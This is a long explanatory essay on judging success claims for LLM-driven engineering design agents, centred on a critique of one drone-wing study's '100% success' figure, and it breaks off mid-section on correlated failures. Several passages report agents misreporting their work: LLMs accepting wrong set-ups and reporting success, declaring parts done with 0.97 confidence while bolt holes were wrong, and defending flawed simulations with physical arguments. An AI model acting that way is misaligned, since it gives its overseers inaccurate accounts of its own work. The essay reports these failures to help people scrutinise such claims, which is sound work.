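# How to judge reliability claims for autonomous engineering design agents

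## How design agents work and what counts as success

A design agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) operates engineering software to turn a written request into a design. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Engineering.ai* that their design agent ran 432 structural simulations of a small drone wing with no failures and no human help, and they concluded that the system was trustworthy. How far that conclusion holds depends on what the software does at each step and what counts as a failure.

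Engineers have long tested parts on a computer before making them. Finite element analysis, the usual method for solid parts, divides a shape into thousands of small pieces and computes how each one deforms under load. The computation is automatic, but setting it up takes expert time because separate programs draw the part, divide it up, solve the equations and extract the results. Design agents automate this setup. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, describe such systems as orchestrating computational workflows by splitting an objective into subtasks, calling specialised tools, evaluating the intermediate results and adjusting the next steps.

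A design agent consists of an LLM and a harness, an ordinary program that controls what text the model receives, which tools it may call, which checks run and when the work stops. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. A success rate therefore applies only to the combination tested, and changing the model or rewriting a check calls for a new measurement.

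### One bracket through the chain

The example in this section is an L-shaped metal bracket that bolts to a wall and carries a load of 900 newtons (N) on its shelf. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (Upadhyay and Reinhart, 2026) describes a system that put a similar part through a seven-stage chain from one written prompt, and the analysis took 87.5 seconds. The system is a good one to follow because it separates the roles of model and code unusually clearly.

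The LLM first reads the client's brief and fills in a structured form with the dimensions, material, loads, supports and type of analysis. It fills some gaps in the brief by rule, so an "aerospace bracket" with no stated material may become aluminium 7075-T6. Ordinary code then checks the form for impossible values, such as a negative stiffness or supports that leave the part free to drift, and returns errors to the model for up to three corrections. Passing this check shows that a value is possible, but is little evidence that the client meant it. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) reports this problem with its own specification for an L-bracket, which gave a 60 by 40 mm base and an 8 mm wall. The part is 40 mm deep if the wall stands inside the base and 48 mm deep if it stands outside. The paper's automatic grader used the 40 mm reading, but the mechanical engineer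 who reviewed the parts chose the 48 mm one.

The agent next builds a parametric model, which defines the part's shape by named dimensions, so that changing "thickness" redraws the whole part. Upadhyay and Reinhart have prewritten code for common shapes, but the L-bracket was not in their catalogue, so the LLM wrote the drawing code. Ordinary code then confirmed that the solid had a positive volume and that every named surface, such as the face that takes the load, existed.

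A meshing program divides the solid into small elements. Code sets their size, making them smaller near holes and notches where the specification requires it.

Next, someone has to specify where the load acts and what holds the part still (the boundary conditions). Here the LLM extracts both from the brief, and code attaches them to the right surfaces of the mesh. Other developers let the LLM do less of the set-up. In *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026), which simulates underground carbon dioxide storage, the LLM extracts the requested parameters, while ordinary code converts units, assigns materials to regions and calculates the starting pressures. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesigned a magnesium stent, but a person set up the whole simulation because weaker LLMs accept wrong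 set-ups and report success.

All of these systems use conventional solver software, but they differ in who writes its instructions. Upadhyay and Reinhart's system routes every job to one of five templates that people wrote and tested. In several other systems, the LLM writes solver code, so it can introduce an invented equation into the calculation.

After the solver runs, post-processing code reduces a large file of numbers to the few that matter, such as peak stress, deflection and mass. The results depend on choices made in this step. Upadhyay and Reinhart found that one way of smoothing stresses over the mesh lowers the peak by 10 to 15%, which is important because engineers use peak stress to judge whether a bracket will break.

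Finally, an optimiser changes the part's dimensions and the cycle repeats. In Engineering.ai, the LLM selects the search method, and statistical code then searches a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to earlier simulation results. Starostina and colleagues instead had the LLM do the search. It proposed each new stent by setting up to about 1,650 values in a design file, and a pipeline then built, meshed, simulated and scored the stent without using the LLM.

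### Recovery loops, and the errors they miss

Any of these steps can fail, and most design agents have a recovery loop that automatically reads the error, changes the set-up and tries again. When a run stops in Engineering.ai, code scans the log and sorts the error into a class with a prescribed remedy. If a fluid-flow calculation diverges, the remedy is to increase the damping and halve the time step. If a boundary has the wrong label, code relabels it. The loop allows three tries, returning to the last good checkpoint between them, and reports failure if none succeeds. Other loops give the log to the LLM and ask it for an edit.

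All of this starts from an error signal, so it works on loud failures, such as the mesher crashing on overlapping surfaces or the solver stopping because nothing holds the bracket to the wall. A silent error is a wrong result that produces no error message. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) shows how nearby values of one setting can cause either kind. A user asks for a simulation of moving atoms with a time step of 2 femtoseconds. If the agent uses 1 femtosecond, the run is slower but still valid. At 10 it crashes, and at 3 it finishes but gives physically wrong results.

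Suppose the agent enters the load on the bracket as 90 N instead of 900 N. In a linear analysis, stress is proportional to load, so every calculated stress is a tenth of its true value, but the stress plot still looks smooth. Or suppose the agent enters steel when the brief specified aluminium. The calculated peak stress barely changes, because in a part made of one material it depends mostly on shape and load. But the real aluminium bracket will bend nearly three times as far as the simulation predicts, and the stress it can bear differs from that of steel.

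Errors of this sort turn up in real projects. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a researcher without training in the physics who built a model of a graphene-growing furnace with LLM help. In one version, the gas entered at 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the mistake remained through thirteen further prompts. In another, the LLM entered a molar mass in grams where the formula needed kilograms. The paper uses the term "false summit" for a simulation that converges and looks plausible but has the wrong physics. In one such case, the LLM defended its wrong results with physical arguments through three revisions of the model. This is a reason to discount an agent's own explanation as evidence.

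A recovery loop can also replace a visible failure with one that goes unnoticed. While Taverniers and colleagues were developing their system, regenerating an input file to clear some warnings also deleted the event that drove the solver, and the simulator exited without computing any time steps. They now restrict the LLM to a local edit, check that the file's required content has survived, and pass the problem to a person once the retries run out. Upadhyay and Reinhart's loop responds to a memory shortage by retrying with a coarser mesh or a different solver method. This is sensible, but a coarser mesh can understate the stress.

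### Verification and validation

Long before LLMs, engineers had names for two of the questions here, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the software solved the equations correctly. Validation means checking whether those equations describe the real object well enough for the purpose. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) quotes the engineer Roache's summary of the difference as solving the equations right versus solving the right equations.

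The arithmetic should be checked before a model is compared with experiment, because the comparison means little while the arithmetic is in doubt. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020), which draws on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2006 guide to the subject, adds that validation holds only for a particular model and a particular intended use. A bracket model validated for a steady load has not been validated for vibration. Validation must also use measurements that were not used to adjust the model. Adjusting a model until it matches a set of data is calibration, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against counting the resulting match as validation.

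### Five levels of success

The lowest level of success is completion, which means the run ends without an error and leaves the expected files. Code can check this easily. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) found that most benchmarks for simulation agents check only whether the generated code runs.

A completed run may still give wrong numbers. Upadhyay and Reinhart simulated a plate with a hole, pulled at 100 megapascals (MPa), for which theory gives a peak stress of 300 MPa. Their solver returned 188 MPa with 164 elements and 300 MPa with about six thousand. Both runs completed, but an engineer who saw only the first would have underestimated the peak stress by more than a third.

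A simulation can pass its physics checks while modeling the wrong problem. Taverniers and colleagues asked for carbon dioxide injection at 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring. The generated inputs set the rate at 5 or 10 kilograms per second and did not stop the injection. The simulation still passed the mass-balance check because the amount of gas in the rock matched the amount injected. In another test, which deliberately bypassed the input checks, the sealing layer above the reservoir had the permeability of the storage rock, yet the run passed every physics check made afterwards.

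A design can fail to meet the brief even when the physics is right. In *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), for example, agents must design a component for a given load, inside a given space, with a safety factor in a target range. An accurate simulation might show that the part is too weak, or the part may not be the one the client ordered. *CADEngBench* (2026) includes a flanged part in which the generated program wrongly tied the bolt circle and the base of a cone to the flange radius. The simulation solved for every version of the part, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa for the reference design.

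Finally, the built object has to work. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design small robots from snap-together parts to cross obstacles. Fifteen designs passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts. The team built all fifteen, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. One cause was a friction pin that held 4.5 newton-millimetres of torque, while the simulator assumed 24.5. The fault lay in the simulated physics, and only physical tests exposed it.

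A claim of success beyond completion needs a check that the agent does not control. Acceptance here means passing such a check, against a reference or a requirement. *Beyond Executable Models* (2026), a benchmark for models of physical systems, fixes its acceptance rules in advance, keeps them out of the agent's workspace and counts a task as passed only if the result passes every applicable check. It also acknowledges that a finite set of test scenarios cannot show that a model is correct everywhere.

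An agent can produce a valid input file every time without ever producing an accepted result. When Taverniers and colleagues gave their LLM documentation and worked examples, the share of structurally valid input files rose from 5 in 20 to 20 in 20, but the number of accepted simulations stayed at zero. It reached 20 in 20 only after ordinary code took over calculating the starting conditions and well pressures. A false success occurs when an agent declares a task done and an independent check finds that it is not. Rodrigues and colleagues give the example of a part delivered with a stated confidence of 0.97 and its bolt holes on the wrong circle.

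### Attempts, cases, tasks and projects

A success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts, cases, tasks or projects. An attempt is one try at a simulation. A case is one configured simulation, however many attempts it takes. A task is one piece of work set for the agent, often with several cases, and a project is a whole design job from brief to result. Here is an invented log for the bracket, a single project with three tasks.

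| Task | Cases | Attempts | Completed on first attempt | Completed in the end | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the thickness | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Choose the corner radius | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Check for vibration | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

The developer can truthfully report a 100% success rate because all ten cases eventually completed. However, only 10 of the 16 attempts (63%) completed, and only 60% of the cases completed on the first attempt. An independent check accepts 80% of the cases and rejects two of the corner-radius cases, where the agent entered the load as 90 N. Two in three tasks have every case accepted. The project as a whole fails, because the stresses in the two wrong cases are ten times too low and an optimiser looking for low stress picks one of them. Optimising over unchecked results generally carries this risk, since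 errors that make a design look better are the most likely to be selected.

Real success rates vary just as much. Shi and Zhang ran one general-purpose agent on 110 fluid-flow cases with a cap on calls to the simulation tools. The agent solved 0.9% of the cases with one call per case, 71.8% with two, and 96.4% with up to ten. The one-call limit is hardly a fair test, since a typical case needs one call for the mesh and another for the solver. The rise from 71.8% to 96.4% came from further calls, which the agent used largely for repairs.

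Upadhyay and Reinhart's LLM produced valid specifications for 9 of 15 prompts on the first try and for all 15 after retries. Three of the 15 prompts were deliberately invalid. The loop reworked them into admissible specifications, which were counted as valid, though a human engineer might well have gone back to the client.

When an agent is run several times, success can mean that at least one run succeeds or that all of them do. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success in three, and about a 42% chance of three in a row, according to Anthropic's guide. Nehme and colleagues counted a robot as working if it crossed the course in any of up to three tries. That is a reasonable rule for a research prototype, but someone buying brackets would want to know the chance that all three attempts succeed. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, each load case gets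 three runs of up to ten iterations, so the result for a single load case may come from as many as thirty simulated designs.

The 432 cases in Xu and colleagues' claim are all variants of one wing within one project, and a case counts as a success if it was completed.

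## Developers' own demonstrations: 432 wing structures without a failure

Xu and colleagues built Engineering.ai from a single LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in five roles, each with its own instructions and software. The "Chief Engineer" reads the client's brief, plans the work and passes tasks to the other four. An aerodynamics agent simulates airflow in OpenFOAM, a free program for computational fluid dynamics (CFD). An acoustic agent estimates noise from formulas fitted to wind-tunnel data. A structural agent draws the part in FreeCAD, meshes it with Gmsh and computes stresses in CalculiX. An optimisation agent searches the results for a better design. The agents communicate through files. For example, the aerodynamics agent writes a file of forces, which the structural agent uses as its loads.

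### From the brief to 432 wings

The one-paragraph brief asks for a light, quiet wing for a small drone. The wing should be made of aluminium 7075-T6, measure 100 mm from front to back (the chord) and 200 mm in span, and fly at 25 to 35 metres per second with its nose tilted up 0 to 6 degrees (the angle of attack). It should weigh as little as possible while keeping a safety factor above 1.5 in cruise, manoeuvres, gusts and landing. The safety factor is the stress the metal can bear divided by the highest stress on it.

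The Chief Engineer agent retrieved 25 publications and chose four wing cross-sections, or airfoils, from a standard series. NACA 0012 and 0015 are symmetric, while NACA 2412 and 4412 curve upward. The aerodynamics agent ran three flow cases for each airfoil, twelve in all, and the acoustic agent computed the noise of each. The overall score gave a weight of 0.6 to the ratio of lift to drag and 0.4 to quietness. NACA 4412 scored highest, and it also had the highest lift coefficient, 0.96, and the highest lift-to-drag ratio, 28.9.

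The structural agent then designed the inside of the wing, a hollow skin stiffened by spars along its length and ribs across it. It tried every combination of three spar widths (0.2 to 2.0 mm), six rib thicknesses (0.5 to 2.0 mm), six skin thicknesses (1.0 to 3.0 mm), two or three spars, and two or three ribs, which gives 3 × 6 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 432 wings. For each wing, the software drew the shape, meshed it, fixed the root, applied the flight loads and computed stress, deflection and mass.

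Finally, the optimisation agent fitted two surrogate models to the results, one for stress and one for mass. Both are Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to every prediction. Of the 432 cases, 345 were used to fit the models and 87 to test them. On the test cases, the models accounted for 86% of the variation in stress and practically all of the variation in mass. A search between the grid points then found a wing with a predicted stress of 224 ± 51 MPa at 125.9 g. Xu and colleagues present this as an 18.1% reduction in stress compared with the best wing in the grid, which had a stress of 274 MPa at 125.4 g. The whole project took two to three hours.

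### What the 432 successes count

Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the workflow achieved "a 100% success rate across over 400 parametric configurations". They add that it had no meshing failures, convergence problems or manual interventions, and describe the result as "validating that the framework is trustworthy".

All 432 cases share one airfoil, one chord and span, one material, one way of holding the wing and one set of loads. The published pseudocode for this stage is a loop that builds a wing from five numbers, meshes it and solves it. Before the loop can work for even one wing, someone or something has to make most of the hard decisions, including how to interpret the brief, which loads to apply and how to write the solver's input. Any mistake in those decisions affects every case, so a load that is ten times too high for one wing is ten times too high for all of them.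 The result is therefore closer to one demonstration repeated over a grid than to 432 design problems. If the successes were independent, they would imply a failure rate below about 0.7%, but that figure does not apply to new design jobs.

The shape does vary a good deal, however. Spar thickness ranges from two sheets of paper to ten times that, and meshing programs often crash where a thin wall meets a curved skin. So the 432 completions are evidence that this drawing and meshing code is robust for this kind of wing.

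It is less clear whether all 432 cases completed on the first attempt. Each case was allowed up to three retries, so the 432 successes could have taken anywhere from 432 to 1,728 attempts, and the paper includes no log of them. In the section on efficiency, Xu and colleagues call mesh quality problems "the most frequent failure type". Those failures may have happened in the flow cases or during development, which would be consistent with zero meshing failures in the structural cases, but the paper does not specify where they occurred.

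They also write that the result validates the structural agent's error handling, but this does not follow. If no structural case ever failed, the error handling was never used, so the 432 cases did not test it. If it did repair some cases, then some first attempts failed and "zero failures" means zero after repair. Besides, most of the published remedies are settings for the flow solver.

The claim about manual interventions also covers only the run, not the preparation, because the paper's list of contributions credits Xu with designing and implementing the wing case and another author with a technical review of the results.

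An appendix compares results from two of the agents with measurements. The aerodynamics agent's drag coefficient for NACA 0012 is within 0.003 of wind-tunnel data at small angles, but the errors are larger near stall. The lowest drag coefficient among the twelve flow cases is 0.014, so an error of 0.003 would be about a fifth of it. The acoustic agent's results are compared with five sets of NASA measurements, and the typical errors are 4.2 to 6.3 decibels (dB). There is no comparison for the structural agent, which produced all 432 cases, although a textbook beam with a known deflection would have been a simple first test.

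### Checking the published numbers

Xu and colleagues publish enough numbers for a reader to check several of them by hand at the higher levels of success.

The choice of airfoil rests on an uneven comparison, because no two airfoils in the twelve flow cases share both a speed and an angle of attack. NACA 4412 reached a lift-to-drag ratio of 28.9 at 4 degrees and 35 metres per second, while the runner-up, NACA 2412, reached 26.5 at 5 degrees and 30 metres per second. NACA 4412 may well be the best of the four for lift, but these cases cannot separate the effect of its shape from the effects of speed and angle. The simulations also appear to be two-dimensional, so they describe an infinitely long wing. A wing this short loses lift around its tips and gains drag, so its real lift-to-drag ratio will be far below 28.9.

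The Reynolds numbers do not match the wing in the brief. A Reynolds number compares the effects of a flow's momentum and viscosity, and it equals speed times chord divided by the air's kinematic viscosity. For sea-level air at 15°C, that viscosity is about 1.46 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second, so a 100 mm chord at 25 metres per second gives about 171,000. The published value is 291,000. The values at all three speeds are about 1.7 times too high, which is consistent with a chord of 170 mm. The mistake may be in one input or only in the table. But wing size also affects loads and noise, and a solver will run without an error with either chord.

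This discrepancy is small compared with the difference in Reynolds number between the flow cases and the appendix. The appendix's wind-tunnel data are for a Reynolds number of 6 million, about 15 times the highest in the wing study. At the study's lower values, air can flow smoothly over much of a wing before it turns turbulent, so a model that treats the whole flow as turbulent may misjudge the drag.

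The noise results contradict the explanation given for them. The published level rises from 135.8 dB at 25 metres per second to 138.9 dB at 35. Decibels are logarithmic, so a rise of 3.1 dB means that the sound power grew by a factor of 10^0.31, or 2.04. The speed grew by a factor of 1.4, which implies that power grows roughly as the square of speed (1.4^2.1 is about 2.04). Xu and colleagues describe this rise as consistent with growth between the fifth and sixth powers. Those powers are reasonable for noise from the trailing edge of a wing, but they would give a rise of 7.3 to 8.8 dB.

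The noise is also identical for all four airfoils at each speed, to a tenth of a decibel. Xu and colleagues call this a remarkable finding and attribute it to noise depending more on speed than on shape. The acoustic agent's formulas come from *Airfoil self-noise and prediction*, by Brooks, Pope and Marcolini, which traces the noise to the boundary layer, the thin layer of slowed air along the wing's surface. That layer changes with the airfoil and the angle of attack. At 25 metres per second, the four cases range from a symmetric airfoil at 0 degrees to a strongly curved one at 5 degrees, so equal noise from all four would be a strange coincidence. A more likely explanation is that the boundary-layer values from the flow simulations never reached the noise formulas, though only the code could confirm this. The noise level is also suspicious because it is around the threshold of pain a metre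 or two from a wing about the size of a paperback, unless the decibels are on some normalised scale that the paper does not mention.

This error, if it is one, affected the design. The brief prioritized low noise, which had a 40% weight in the score. Because the noise term did not differ between the airfoils, the system chose one on lift and drag alone.

#### Stress and safety factor

The stresses in the study reach 680 MPa. According to Quickparts' *Aluminum 7075* (2024), a copy of a standard data sheet, 7075-T6 typically begins to deform permanently (yield) at 503 MPa and breaks at 572 MPa. At 680 MPa, the safety factor against yield would be 0.74, and the wing would break. A linear analysis does not include a breaking point, so it can return a stress higher than the metal could carry.

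A safety factor of 1.5 allows a peak stress of 503 / 1.5 = 335 MPa. This assumes that the published stresses are peaks under the worst of the four loads, which the paper does not specify, and that the limit is yield. Protolabs' *Aluminum 7075-T651/T6* gives thin sheet a lower yield strength of 434 to 476 MPa, which reduces the allowable stress to between 289 and 317 MPa. The best wing in the grid, at 274 MPa, passes under either limit. If the published stresses are right, some of the 432 wings certainly fail the brief, as expected in a sweep meant to find out which designs are bad. Xu and colleagues do not report how many fail, so the acceptance rate against the client's own requirement is unknown, though below 100%.

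The optimiser's published formulation also has no constraint on the safety factor. It minimises stress and mass together, within limits on the dimensions. The brief was to design the lightest wing that is safe enough. A wing stressed to 224 MPa has a safety factor of 2.2 against typical yield strength, so a lighter wing with a smaller margin might have fitted the brief better.

A rough hand calculation raises a larger doubt about these stresses. Take the highest published lift coefficient, 0.96, at the top speed of 35 metres per second. With an air density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre and a wing area of 0.02 square metres, the lift is

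½ × 1.225 × 35² × 0.02 × 0.96 ≈ 14.4 N,

about the weight of a bottle of water and a half. Spread evenly over a wing that sticks out 200 mm from its root, this load has an average lever arm of 100 mm and bends the root with a moment of 1.44 newton-metres. A 1 mm skin in the shape of NACA 4412, without any spars, has a section modulus of roughly 490 cubic millimetres (the section modulus measures how well a cross-section's shape resists bending). Dividing the moment by it gives a stress of about 3 MPa.

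Tripling the load for the 3 g landing case, and tripling the stress again for a sharp internal corner, brings the stress to about 27 MPa. The published peak for the best wing in the grid is ten times as high. Either the loads were much higher than the flow results imply, or the published peaks are partly a product of the mesh. At a perfectly sharp inner corner, the computed stress keeps rising as the elements shrink, without settling on a value. The study reports its peaks at the joints between spars and skin, where it also refines the mesh. Repeating the analysis of one wing with finer and finer meshes would show whether the peak stress settles, but the paper reports no such test for the structure.

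If the hand estimate is closer to the truth, every wing in the grid is many times stronger than the brief requires. The client should then get the lightest one, which has a published mass of 78 g, and the recommended wing carries about 48 g of unnecessary metal. If the published stresses are right instead, some of the 432 wings are unsafe. An engineer would want to know which is true before cutting any metal, but the success rate is the same in both cases.

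#### Mass and the predicted optimum

The published masses do not fit the published dimensions either. The outline of a NACA 4412 with a 100 mm chord is about 205 mm long. Over a 200 mm span, a closed skin 1 mm thick, the thinnest in the grid, has a volume of about 41 cubic centimetres, or slightly less because the upper and lower skins merge at the trailing edge. At the alloy's density of 2.81 grams per cubic centimetre, that skin weighs about 110 g without ribs or spars, yet the lightest wing in the study weighs 78 g. A 3 mm skin alone should weigh about 300 g, but the heaviest published wing weighs 178 g. The masses would make more sense for a shorter wing, perhaps one half of a 200 mm wingspan, but the paper does not mention one. The surrogate's near-perfect score for mass does not resolve the discrepancy, because it measures how well the surrogate reproduces the simulated masses, including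 any error in them.

The headline improvement of 18.1% is a prediction from the surrogate, and its uncertainty of ± 51 MPa is as large as the 50 MPa improvement. If that uncertainty is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, there is about a one-in-six chance that the new wing is no better than the one already in the grid. The true chance is probably higher, because a search for the lowest predicted stress tends to end up where the surrogate predicts too low. The pseudocode includes a final simulation of the optimised wing, but the results section reports only the prediction. One more structural run would have taken a couple of minutes at most, judging by the time for the whole project. In their conclusions, Xu and colleagues also give 224 MPa as the lower end of the range from the stress analysis, but no simulation produced that value if 274 MPa was the lowest stress in the grid.

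### The case for the claim

Automating this chain is still useful. The structural agent moved 432 shapes through three programs, work that normally takes up expert time. Completing the whole sweep also matters, because the designs that fail to mesh are often the extreme ones, and an optimiser needs data on those. An engineer who checked the loads and mesh on one wing before starting the loop, then re-simulated the best design, could get a lot of value from the other 431 runs. A mistake repeated in every case is also easier to fix, since one correction and a few hours of computing repair them all.

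How much time Engineering.ai saves is uncertain. The paper's abstract describes a reduction from weeks to hours, and its conclusions describe a reduction from days to minutes, but nobody timed an engineer on the same wing.

Xu and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their abstract. They write that the LLM occasionally makes physically implausible suggestions, so the system needs robust validation. They worry that easy access will bring in users who cannot interpret the results, and they consider the opacity of some LLM decisions a problem for critical applications. Performance dropped when they used smaller open models. They also acknowledge that they fixed the sequence of steps to make results reproducible, which leaves the system less able to adapt to unforeseen situations. The appendix describes the flow and noise predictions as useful for preliminary design, a sensible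 claim that the evidence broadly supports for the flow agent at small angles. Calling the system "trustworthy" is a much stronger claim, especially for the structural results.

A developer's demonstration shows that a particular model and harness completed a particular job at least once, at a certain cost, and it lets others copy the method. It is poor evidence of how often the system will succeed for someone else, because the developer chooses the problem, writes the harness with that problem in mind, defines success and decides when the system is ready for the published run. This is normal in research and doesn't require bad faith. But the resulting success rate partly reflects how well the developer prepared for the test, and a buyer with a different wing, or a pump, can't separate out that effect. Developers can make their demonstrations more informative by publishing what went wrong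 along the way.

### Two other demonstrations

Feng, Xu and Chu (2025) made a very similar claim in *OpenFOAMGPT 2.0*, about six months before Engineering.ai. Their system turns a written request into a finished flow simulation, and they report "100% success and reproducibility rates across over 450 simulations". All three also co-wrote the Engineering.ai paper, and their system became the core of its aerodynamics agent. Pandey, Xu and colleagues (2025) were more cautious about the first version, writing in *OpenFOAMGPT* in January 2025 that human oversight "remains crucial" for accuracy.

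*Agent4FreeFem* (Cui, Gong and Zhu, 2026) automates topology optimisation, in which an algorithm determines where to keep material in a block and where to leave holes. Cui, Gong and Zhu also report that every run passed, but they publish far more about how each run reached that result.

| | Xu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 432 of 432 | 455 of 455 | 2,050 of 2,050 |
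| Different problems | 1 wing | 5 flow problems | 16 problems in linear and nonlinear versions, plus 2 others |
| What varies within a problem | 5 dimensions | Settings such as speed and pressure; many runs are exact repeats | 3 settings of the optimiser |
| Meaning of success | The structural run completed | Not defined | The run passed its runtime checks |
| Failed first tries published | No | No | Yes, for each case and stage |

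#### OpenFOAMGPT 2.0

Most of the 455 runs are repeats. Feng and colleagues ran each series of simulations between two and ten times, and in one experiment they ran the same simulation a hundred times. At most 129 simulations are distinct, and 100 of those differ only in the pressure that drives fluid through one porous sample. Repetition tests consistency, which matters because LLMs can give different answers to the same request, and a system that sets up a case differently each time would be hard to use. But the developers had set the model's randomness to zero, and a system can repeat a wrong set-up as consistently as a right one. Their section on trustworthiness treats it almost entirely as reproducibility.

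The 100% success rate applies only to "well-formulated user queries". The recovery loop also returns each error to the LLM until the simulation succeeds, with no stated limit on the number of tries, so the system can hardly record a failure unless someone stops the run.

The simulated velocities match the exact solution for flow through a plain channel, both with one fluid and with two in layers. These two problems make up 50 of the 455 runs. For the porous sample, the system refined the mesh until the result changed by less than 2%, which is sound verification. In the motorcycle case, the mesh came ready-made, and Feng and colleagues do not compare the drag with any measurement.

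Even a careful success count can miss small deviations. One series simulated porous samples of eight sizes, and the mesh was supposed to be equally fine in all of them. Seven have 150 cells per millimetre. The eighth, which is 2.5 mm long, should have 375 cells along its length, but the paper lists 400, although Feng and colleagues write that the system identified all the parameters correctly. The discrepancy may be only a misprint, and it is harmless because a finer mesh is, if anything, more accurate. However, a simulation with too few cells would also have run to completion.

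Developers who use more varied cases report lower success rates. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026), for example, lists ChatCFD with 82.1% of cases executed and 68.1% physically faithful, but warns against directly comparing studies that count different things.

#### Agent4FreeFem

Cui and colleagues divide the work into four stages. An LLM first turns the written problem into a formal specification and labels every value as taken from the client's text or filled in by the model. Later stages may not change the values from the client. The LLM then writes the solver program, the harness runs it with 64 combinations of optimiser settings, and a last stage repairs programs that crash and looks at the finished designs. Each repair loop is limited to eleven attempts, after which the case goes to a person.

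The count of 2,050 successes has the same weakness as the 432. Each working program runs 64 times with different settings, so 2,048 of the successes come from 32 programs. But Cui and colleagues publish the number of rounds for every case, so readers can work out how often the first try passed. The specification did not pass its checks on the first try in any of the 32 cases. It needed 4.4 rounds on average, and ten of the eleven allowed in the worst case. Eleven of the 32 solver programs passed their checks on the first try. After these checks, 12 of the 32 programs still failed at least once when the harness started them, and the repair loop fixed each one.

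So a developer could describe the same system as 100% successful with the loop or 0% successful on the first try at a specification. The 100% figure suggests that the loop works on these problems, and the 0% figure shows how much the results depend on it.

The paper also separates completion from quality more clearly than the other two. Many of the 64 designs in each case were useless. Some barely changed from the starting pattern, some broke into disconnected pieces, and some ended up almost empty or almost solid. These useless designs all count among the 2,050 runs that passed. A case passed the final automatic check if a vision model found at least one plausible design among the 64, and human inspectors then picked the design to publish.

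Cui and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they removed parts of their system and tested the specification stage on eight cases. The full system produced a valid specification for all eight. Removing any one of the library's worked examples, the detailed instructions or the record of earlier repairs reduced that to six. Removing the manual knowledge, a set of rules and patterns specific to these problems, reduced it to two. With only eight cases, the difference between six and eight may be partly chance, but the drop to two is hard to explain by chance. Success therefore depends heavily on what people wrote into the harness about this kind of problem, and anyone applying the system to a different kind should expect to rewrite that material.

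None of these checks guarantees that the physics is right. For the pressure vessel, the published equation sets the force on the pressurised face equal to the pressure times the outward normal, which would make the fluid pull on the lid instead of pushing it. The sign does not affect the best shape for this objective, because the material law treats stretching and squeezing alike. It may also be a misprint that is not in the code. In a problem with contact or buckling, the same error would change the design.

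In a final experiment, Cui and colleagues planted 48 errors in working programs, one from each of six classes in each of eight cases. The system repaired all 48, usually in one or two rounds. Here the system had to find errors that were known to exist, and Engineering.ai lacks this kind of evidence for its own error handling. The test was somewhat generous, though, because the six classes come from the list of errors that the system's checks look for, and those same checks decided whether each repair had worked. Every trial also began with a correct specification, so the experiment does not show what happens when the specification misstates the client's problem.

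## What a run of successes proves statistically

A system that occasionally fails can still pass a long test by luck. When a test records no failures, as in Xu and colleagues' 432 cases, we can calculate the highest plausible failure rate. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that each gets one try, and that the check catches every failure. All three assumptions are doubtful for a design agent, and the result changes a great deal without them.

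### The bound from a clean record

Call the chance of failure in one trial p. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean record improbable, and by convention statisticians rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest p left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes n independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend that surgeons use it when they read of an operation that has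 had no complications in more than 30 patients.

| Clean independent trials | Highest failure rate they leave open (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 432 | 0.69% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Engineering.ai's record fits three of these rows, depending on whether the unit is a structural case (432), a flow case (12) or a project (one). A system that fails 19 design jobs in 20 would still get its first one right 5% of the time, so a single success rules out very few failure rates.

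The table also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 trials without a failure, showing 99.9% takes 2,995, and each additional nine takes about ten times as many.

If one of the 432 cases had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would have risen from 0.69% to 1.1%, so admitting to a single failure does little harm to a developer's reliability claim. A perfect score is also weak evidence that the failure rate is zero, because a system that fails on average once in about 620 trials has an even chance of completing 432 without a failure.

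The bound covers only the kind of failure the developer counted, here a run that does not complete, and only work like that in the test. As Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, two people with identical software can see different failure rates because one of them often asks for tasks that make it fail.

### Cases that fail together

The 0.69% figure is a fair guide to whether another wing from the same grid would complete, but not to whether the next project would, because the 432 cases share one set-up and so are not independent.

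Statisticians describe this kind of dependence with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if cases within a project fail independently and 1 if they all succeed or all fail together. A standard formula from survey sampling converts n correlated cases into an effective number of independent ones:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

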